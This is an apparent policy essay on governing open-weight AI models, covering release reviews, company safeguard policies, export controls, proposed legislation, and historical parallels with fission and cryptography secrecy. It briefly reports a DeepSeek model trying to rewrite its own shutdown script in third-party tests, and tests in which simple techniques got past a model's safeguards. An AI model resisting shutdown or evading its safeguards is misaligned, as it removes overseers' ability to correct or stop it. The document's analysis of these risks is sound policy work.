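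Open models also help defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software that includes the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It has offered to scan open-source projects, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. Volunteers who maintain small projects were never likely to be chosen as trusted partners, so a downloadable model may be the first strong one they can use freely. But attackers get the model on the same day, and in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

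So 30 days is long enough for officials to learn what a model can do, warn the most exposed organisations and get some of the worst flaws fixed. It is too short to fix a backlog of thousands of flaws, and even the draft's 90 days would not have been enough for equipment that its owners update once a year.

### When a rival releases first

Some developers have reserved the right to relax their own safeguards if a rival is less careful. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. If another developer releases a system with high or critical dangerous abilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and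 keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate.

These clauses apply the idea of marginal risk to a company's own safeguards. But almost any filter would meet the condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival when that rival is an open-weight model, because users can remove the model's safeguards. The main constraint would be the requirement not to raise overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement.

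The clauses cover safeguards and do not mention review periods, but a company that accepts this reasoning for its filters will find it hard to reject for its release dates. If a comparable open model came out on day 20 of a 30-day review, the company could argue that the last ten days would protect nobody, and under a voluntary system it could stop waiting. It might also want to relax the filters the government was testing. Officials who wanted the full 30 days would need a reason that does not depend on denying others the capability, such as a flaw the testers were close to finding, or would have to rely on the company's fear of what Commerce might do.

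## Laws, trade controls and company policies that reach open-weight models

The American review does not cover open-weight models, but developers, legislators and trade officials can influence them in other ways. Measures taken before publication can keep a model's weights from spreading. After publication, governments can still influence who hosts, buys or uses the model.

### DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights

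On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will manage the most serious risks from its models. The company still favours open weights, but it now approves hosted service and downloadable weights separately. A model cleared for its website and API will not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish, leaving out the filters it runs on its own servers. It will then compare the model in each risk area with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed ones. The result places the model in one of three tiers, described in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*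 (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis against "red lines", strict safeguards and committee approval |
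| L3 | At least equal to the closed frontier | Evidence of a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, an internal record and committee approval |

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management and from teams such as security, legal and product. It can invite outside experts. DeepSeek says it will not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

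Concordia AI had published tests of a DeepSeek model about a week earlier. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters, and 12% of the time with them. Anyone who downloaded the weights would have the model without those filters, which is a good reason to test it that way.

The tiers have a weakness, because they depend on what other developers have already released. If DeepSeek finishes a model that is better at hacking than any open-weight model, it belongs in L2 and the committee has to approve publication. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and needs only the ordinary evaluations, although it is as dangerous as before. If every open-weight developer adopted this policy, the first to reach a dangerous level of ability would face a strict check and the rest a much lighter one, so a single careless developer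 could weaken the checks on all the others. DeepSeek could defend the policy with the same marginal-risk reasoning that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's release.

L3 will probably rarely apply to hacking as long as open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. L2 matters more in practice because it applies whenever DeepSeek is about to take the lead among open-weight developers. But nobody outside DeepSeek enforces the policy, and 刘 doubts that AI companies will reliably keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

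### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government could add its own check through the export controls it proposed on 16 October 2026. They would apply to 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. In June, by contrast, the United States treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export.

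The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it does not restrict existing open-weight models. It also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. But if officials treat the first posting of a new model's weights as an export, a developer whose model is on the list would need a licence before publishing, and the government could examine the model before deciding whether to allow its release.

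That would give Beijing a power over Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek that Washington lacks. It is uncertain whether Beijing would use it for safety. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims, but it also said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and a simplified licence might require little more than filling in a form. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

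### European duties for models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act already places legal duties on the developers of some open-weight models. It exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from certain paperwork, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

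The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply, and its signatories commit to adopting a safety and security framework.

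The developer tests the model and doesn't need anyone's approval before releasing it. The European Commission can evaluate the model itself, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would remove a closed model from use in Europe, but for an open-weight model it would remove only the official download, and copies already downloaded would remain.

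The Act therefore influences open-weight releases mainly by making developers worry, before they publish, about what they could lose. Amazon has a large European business to protect, while a Chinese company that releases model weights for free and sells little in Europe has much less to lose. European companies that build products on those weights may still press the Chinese company for proof that it complied.

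### Three bills in Congress

American states have so far passed only mild AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the states' most demanding bills made little progress, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. The three bills before Congress in December 2026 are much stronger. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

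Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it.

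| | SAFE AI | MONITOR | FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models or developers | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations licensed by Commerce |
| How the government can block a release | The commerce secretary can stop a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | No covered model can come out without approval | Emergency power, with no binding federal safety standards |
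| Point at which the check applies to open weights | Before any outside deployment | Before release | The July text counts making a model available for copying as deployment |

Publishing weights is a release in the ordinary sense of the word, so SAFE AI and MONITOR would cover open-weight developers unless the bills explicitly exempted them. The July text of the third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), specifies that a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others for use, modification or copying. It also lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first sold access to a model and published its weights a month later could therefore face a second assessment, which is sensible.

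Other parts of the July text could exempt open-weight developers. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, so it would not apply to a developer that got similar abilities from less computing. The independent organisations would assess only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year.

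The definition of catastrophic risk also raises the question of comparable models, because it includes weapon-making help that is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that help anyone can get from a downloaded Kimi model is publicly available, so its own model adds no such risk. A separate clause weakens that argument because it excludes publicly accessible information only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. The drafters apparently did not want developers to use one model's release to exempt another, but they should say so in both clauses.

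Foreign developers are harder to reach. The July text applies to entities in "interstate or foreign commerce", which is broad enough to cover a Chinese company with American customers, but American evaluators are unlikely to be allowed to work inside DeepSeek. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the government should handle the risk from Chinese models the same way it handles the risk from any other model, through mandatory safety testing. If a model is published in China, American officials would often have to test it after release and then act against the American companies that host or sell it.

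In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. Courts that have allowed officials to license speech have generally required short deadlines and quick judicial review. A regulator that could take months to decide on an application would be vulnerable to a legal challenge under that standard.

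Delay is a particular problem for the SAFE AI bill. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by well under a year, so by then people could probably download models as capable as the closed ones on sale in December 2026.

### Where American export controls can act

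Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For example, a US rule from January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations to any country, with a presumption of denial for most destinations. But the rule did not cover open weights, because export law generally does not cover published software and technology, according to a law-firm note in the National Law Review.

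Under the rule, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India, but it did not need one to publish the same kind of file to the whole world. The essay *The Open Weight Paradox* takes its title from this result. The rule excluded published weights for a practical reason. As Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out, governments cannot contain a file's distribution after publication. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

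Controls would work better before the developer publishes the weights. Commerce might send an American company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, this time requiring a licence to post the weights. The argument that no export takes place would be weaker than it was for a hosted model, because the file itself would cross borders. But Commerce would have to know about the model in advance, which is hard when the voluntary review exempts it.

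Computing power is another, and the one that reaches Chinese developers. To train their next model, they need advanced chips, which they can buy, or rent from a cloud company. According to the law firm Masuda Funai's *Beyond the Chip*, guidance that accompanied the May 2025 rescission warned American cloud providers that they could need licences, depending on what they knew about a customer's training work. Such controls might delay a future open-weight model but don't affect models that are already public.

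Commerce can also add a foreign company to its Entity List, so that others need a licence to send it American goods or technology. It listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, but the company still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. The listing may have delayed those models or made them more expensive. It did not stop Americans from using them, because the list restricts what people send to a company, not what they download from it.

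### Hosting, government purchasing and business use

Many users of large open-weight models rent access from a hosting company that owns the necessary hardware. That company can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which defends open models and opposes export controls on them, says the firms that provide access are often in the best position to act. Duties on hosts would restore some of the safeguards lost when the weights are published, while researchers and hospitals could still download the weights. A ransomware group with its own servers, or a host in another country, would avoid these duties, so they would work best against less skilled attackers who need a convenient service.

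Purchasing rules on DeepSeek had a different purpose, which was mainly to protect users' data. In early 2025, Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked or banned the DeepSeek app on government devices, while NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use DeepSeek, according to CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*. The concern about data does not apply in the same way to downloaded weights, since a company can run them on its own machines and send nothing to China.

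On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. Their report found that start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The Record, in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

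These limits could protect an agency from a contractor whose model has a hidden flaw. They would do almost nothing to stop criminals from misusing models, because the limits apply only to federal contractors. They would probably not change what Chinese developers publish either, since an American company that downloads a free model may never have paid its developer.

Federal purchasing rules could do more if they depended on testing rather than the developer's nationality. If federal contractors could use an open-weight model only when its developer had let CAISI examine it before publication, Amazon and Nvidia would have a commercial reason to submit their models, and a Chinese developer that wanted American business customers might too. Such a rule would also address smaller developers' fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

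A general ban on open-weight models is much less promising. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement one. Copies on private computers are the obvious obstacle.

### The costs of restriction

Any effective limit on open-weight models would also affect people with good reasons to use them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) credits such models with enabling breakthrough research and giving more people access to powerful tools, but says existing rules are not equipped for the risks. Safety researchers would lose the ability to repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same weights, which they cannot do with a closed model that its developer keeps changing.

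Restricting open-weight models could also leave more of the world dependent on a few companies. Just Security published an argument that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build frontier models and that many cannot afford to rely entirely on expensive closed ones. The Center for a New American Security's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the future of open weights as a matter of "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. In June 2026, for example, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours, which could not have happened with a model on their own servers.

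Chinese open models still leave some dependence on the supplier. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) compares them to Huawei's telecom business, arguing that China gives away the weights, sells the products around them and gains from customers who cannot easily leave. The warning is fair for updates, support and cloud services. But unlike an API customer, a ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it after a dispute with the supplier.

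According to the same Just Security article, if Washington stopped American open releases, it would probably not slow China and would push the world's users towards Chinese models. For now, it would also bring little benefit. The best American open-weight model still trailed the best Chinese one in early December, so keeping it private would have denied attackers almost nothing. That would change if an American company were about to publish a model well ahead of every other open one. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a position that fits both cases. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt their developers from reducing foreseeable risks.

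### Signs of restraint among open-weight developers

More open-weight developers now test their models before publishing them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted growing concern about risk as Chinese AI companies progressed rapidly. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in stages, and DeepSeek has now written a similar separation of stages into its rules. The two efforts are linked through Concordia AI, a safety organisation that wrote one risk framework with Z.ai and another with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from the second framework. Concordia's considerable influence is encouraging, but it also means that the trend depends on few people.

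There is much less evidence that developers will refuse to publish model weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on long network attacks, about five months after the US government restricted Mythos 5. A developer that held back a similar model after Moonshot's release would have lost users and prevented little harm.

DeepSeek's policy was only days old in early December, so its committee had no track record yet. The committee's first hard case will come when DeepSeek has a model more dangerous than any available for download and expects a competitor to publish a similar one within weeks.

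## Fission research, 1939–1945: withholding papers while rivals publish

In March 1939, physicists in New York had a result that might one day help someone build a bomb. They asked a Paris laboratory working on the same problem to delay publication, but it refused. A year later, American physicists tried again and kept nearly all new work on nuclear fission out of print until after the war.

### The physics at stake

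Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, such as uranium's, after a neutron strikes it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in December 1938. If each fission releases neutrons, they can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction.

Let *k* be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. One fission then leads to *kⁿ* fissions in the *n*th round, so the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With *k* = 2, the eightieth round would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Some neutrons always escape or hit nuclei that do not split, so a chain reaction needs well over one new neutron per fission. In January 1939 nobody had shown that fission released any neutrons.

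Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), Spencer Weart's history based on private papers and interviews, leading British physicists were unimpressed and thought the reaction he had in mind would not work. They were right about the versions he was then considering.

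When Szilard brought up secrecy in New York in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by preparing for it.

### The first attempt

On 2 February Szilard sent the first letter in his correspondence with Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the Paris group. He warned of bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", but did not yet ask Joliot to do anything. He said that a cable might follow if physicists in America agreed to hold back papers. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about fission research and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and the Paris group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea.

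In mid-March Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The experiment was difficult because they had to bombard uranium with neutrons to split it, then pick out the few new neutrons from the many they had supplied. Only the Columbia physicists were doing similar work, and they had just found the same thing. The Columbia group estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction seem barely possible.

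On 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, the Columbia group sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. When the Paris paper reached New York, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep, but Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission. He also expected silence to put pressure on Joliot, since Columbia could read the Paris results without sharing its own.

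On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled a definite plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted it would work. A group in Washington also promised to hold back its future papers, and the organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*.

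Joliot replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. Szilard asked again, and Joliot answered that it was better to publish. Columbia then released its own papers.

On 7 April the Paris group sent *Nature* a second paper, which put the number of neutrons per fission between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. After it appeared on 22 April, George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and German scientists wrote two separate letters to their authorities, one to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to ask for support.

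### Why the Paris group published

Joliot explained the refusal to Szilard on 19 April. He said that other people were working on fission, and that scientific journals and newspapers had already described the energy it might release. He accepted an agreement in principle but thought it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study fission.

Members of the group later gave Weart and other interviewers more reasons. They believed in open science, and they needed money to develop nuclear power, which they expected to arrive long before any bomb. If they waited and someone else broke the agreement, they could lose credit and funding. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a plan that seemed to come from two refugees with little influence. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. They thought manuscripts passed among laboratories in four countries would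 probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

An error by Science Service, an American news agency, made things worse. It reported that the Washington group had already made the Paris discovery, but that group had actually seen "delayed" neutrons, which come out seconds after fission and which Szilard considered harmless. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's account of the bomb project, instead blames a letter that the *Physical Review* had received before all the Americans had joined the plan. Joliot's cable, which names Science Service, is better evidence.

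Weart judges that Szilard's campaign almost succeeded, which seems generous. Szilard could not have met Joliot's condition, because the plan deliberately excluded laboratories in dictatorships, and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves. An agreement might still have delayed German work by some months, since the second Paris paper prompted the letters to the German authorities. Almost a hundred articles on fission had appeared around the world by October 1939, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

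### Persuading one author at a time

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the still-neutral United States and Soviet Union kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy. At a meeting in late April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

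Szilard had already started asking authors to delay publication, and most of the work in the table stayed out of print because he or a senior colleague made such a request.

| Work held back | Physicists | What it would have told a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor calculations, February 1940 | Szilard | A uranium reactor would probably work |
| Doctoral thesis, April 1940 | Herbert Anderson | How uranium absorbs neutrons |
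| Measurement of carbon, spring 1940 | Anderson and Fermi | Carbon absorbs very few neutrons |
| Theoretical paper, May 1940 | Louis Turner | A reactor could make a new element suitable for bombs |
| Two letters on plutonium, after December 1940 | Glenn Seaborg's group | Turner's predicted element exists |

The carbon measurement may have mattered most. The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and carbon is cheap and plentiful. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, persuaded him to agree. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

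Weart suggests that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But a working German reactor would still have been far from a bomb, and the historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on the whole German project. The secrecy also hurt the Allies, because British researchers too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

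This informal method failed when scientists didn't realize their work was relevant to fission. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made element 93, now called neptunium. They had seen no connection to fission, so they had no reason to ask anyone's advice. But making element 93 was the first and most important step in the process that Turner had agreed to keep quiet about, and scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

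### The Breit committee

That spring, before the letter on element 93 appeared, the University of Wisconsin physicist Gregory Breit had proposed that the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, set up a committee to control publication. The protests helped win support for the proposal. Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, chaired the main committee, and Breit led the subcommittee on uranium. The subcommittee's name referred to isotopes because Breit did not want to mention uranium, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Gregory Breit* (1975), the notes of an interview with Weart.

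According to Smyth, editors who doubted whether they should publish a paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the subcommittee's other members, who included Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and then told the editor what they had decided. The subcommittee cleared harmless papers for publication. A few researchers could still read the sensitive ones, much as trusted partners get early access to an AI model under the American executive order.

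The committee had no legal power over authors or editors, and neither did the National Security Agency when it later reviewed cryptography papers. Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards and the government's uranium committee, was a member of Breit's subcommittee, so Weart slightly overstates its independence when he describes the reviewers as physicists working without government participation. Szilard was not a member, and Breit recalled some prejudice against him.

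Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating, across every field of research relevant to defence. Smyth does not say how many papers were reviewed or withheld, but he reports that editors eventually sent the committee almost none because most physicists had gone into war work. He also praises the scientists' "complete cooperation". Smyth had worked on the project and was writing an official account, but no evidence has emerged that any author defied the committee.

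To get credit, authors had to trust Breit's promise to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Szilard had worried about young physicists, who had not yet made their names, and had suggested a special fund to supplement their salaries. The government's uranium committee left the matter to the scientists. The *Physical Review* published the withheld studies in 1946, after three leading physicists had debated the timing in letters described by APS News (2024). Seaborg's group, whose plutonium letters Inference (2021) mentions, therefore waited about five years, and someone who held back a paper in early 1940 waited six.

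### What had changed since 1939

The war removed most of the competition that had worried Joliot. By June 1940 British, French and German scientists had stopped publishing on fission, so an American who waited ran little risk that a foreign rival would publish the same result. The AI equivalent would be if Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek had stopped publishing weights for their own reasons before the US government asked American developers to wait.

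The war also changed opinions. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan and Abelson worked, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. But France was now collapsing, and Lawrence felt that Americans were "essentially on a war basis". The new request also came from a committee of the National Research Council, so it was harder to dismiss than the earlier cable from two refugees.

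The committee could stop papers through the journals. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so an editor could block a paper like McMillan and Abelson's even when its authors saw no danger in it. The organisers had Tate's help in 1939 too, but they could not control European journals. *Nature* printed the second Paris paper three weeks after the organisers had asked for its cooperation. If *Nature* had refused the paper, the Paris group could presumably have published it in a French journal.

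### What the silence revealed

The committee could not withhold papers already in print. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton began work on the critical mass, the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction. They started from a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain after wondering whether he should. In a later paper, which the German invasion kept out of print, they estimated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) proposed military work on uranium and cited mostly foreign research.

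The absence of papers also gave Soviet physicists evidence of secret work. In 1940, Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's leader, as later saying that the lack of any American response helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb. While serving as an air force lieutenant, Flerov noticed that foreign papers on fission had stopped appearing and concluded that the work had become secret. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

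Flerov was right, but Peierls, reviewing a book by Holloway in The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have changed anything. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. Moscow received it in October 1941 but did nothing at first, partly because German troops were approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small project on 28 September 1942, after information about German work arrived. Flerov could also infer from the missing papers only that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, not that carbon would work as a moderator.

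The National Academy and the National Research Council publicly announced that Americans were censoring research, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Breit's committee could not have hidden this reduction by approving more papers, because the physicists who would have written them were busy with war work.

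## Cryptography papers and the NSA since 1977

The National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which AI models count as covered frontier models, first tried voluntary review in 1981, when it began inviting American researchers to send it their cryptography papers before publication. The physicists who withheld fission papers were under the pressure of war and mostly trusted the colleagues who reviewed them, whereas the cryptographers worked in peacetime and their reviewer was a spy agency that benefited when foreign codes stayed weak.

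### The clash over academic research

Governments did most serious work on codes until the mid-1970s. Then academics, above all Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, developed public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, scheduled several papers on the new methods for a 1977 symposium.

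Before the symposium, Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, warned the society by letter that it and the authors might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The IEEE went ahead with the symposium. Faculty advisers presented some students' papers to ensure their universities' legal support. Hellman spoke for two students, including Ralph Merkle, whose later work tested the voluntary review.

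The government took no action over the symposium, but it did impose secrecy orders on inventors. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and a foundation linked to the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret from everyone except federal agents or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason or end date and did not say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

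The NSA had good reason to worry that foreign governments reading the papers might adopt codes it could not break, or notice weaknesses in the codes they already used. The agency also feared for American codes, because the equipment stayed in service for decades. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. But Wallerstein also points out that businesses needed strong encryption to prevent fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could damage national security.

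Inman, unusually, argued the agency's case in public. Some people thought the government had too much power over outside researchers, but Inman said in a speech, "in candor, my concern is that the government has too little" (quoted in *Regulating Contested Reality*, Technology's Stories). According to The Encryption Compendium, an online guide to encryption, the NSA wanted Congress to limit publication by law, but neither Congress nor the Carter administration supported this. By 1980 the Justice Department had also concluded that applying the arms-export rules to publications was unconstitutional. Inman therefore had to appeal for cooperation.

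The NSA had more influence over researchers who needed federal money. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, agreed to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals, though it would disregard objections given without reasons. In 1980 Inman objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA public-key system. The NSF funded Adleman anyway, but reserved the right to review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, considered such terms contrary to its policy and unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts. Rivest received a grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF agreed on different wording.

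### The voluntary review of 1981

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper, but rejected the idea partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had obtained a security clearance for the work, so they had not seen the NSA's secret evidence. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

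Under a 1981 proposal, the NSA would consult technical societies and then announce the research areas in which it wanted to see manuscripts. Authors in those areas could send the agency a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, explaining its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to accept the committee's advice.

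Davida, the only member to vote against the plan, opposed any restraint. He argued in a minority report that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful against working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that it needed control. Companies raised the same worry about the AI review in 2026. Compulsory review of cryptography papers never followed.

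When Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised security concerns about only two. It settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a considerable share. But the figures cover only papers that researchers chose to submit, and those who expected an objection had the most reason not to submit theirs.

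The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough, might get through the review and do serious damage. It also disliked receiving manuscripts at the same time as the journals, because other people would have copies before it could object. Under the AI executive order, the government's 30 days come before other partners receive the model, which avoids this problem for closed models.

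A 1984 law-review note, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged that the voluntary review had failed and called for legislation. That judgment was harsh, since the system had settled the only disputes Wallerstein records, but it was fair about the weakness that most concerned the NSA, which was that no one had to submit a breakthrough paper. The practice then faded as the field grew. Researchers held their own conferences, companies hired cryptographers, and fewer cryptographers saw a reason to ask the NSA for comments.

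### Merkle's paper of 1989

In 1989 Merkle was working at Xerox and had written a paper on ciphers fast enough to run in software without special chips. Xerox submitted the paper to the NSA, which asked the company, on national security grounds, not to publish it. Xerox agreed, but other people already had copies. John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, obtained one from a source he did not name and posted it to an internet discussion group that summer.

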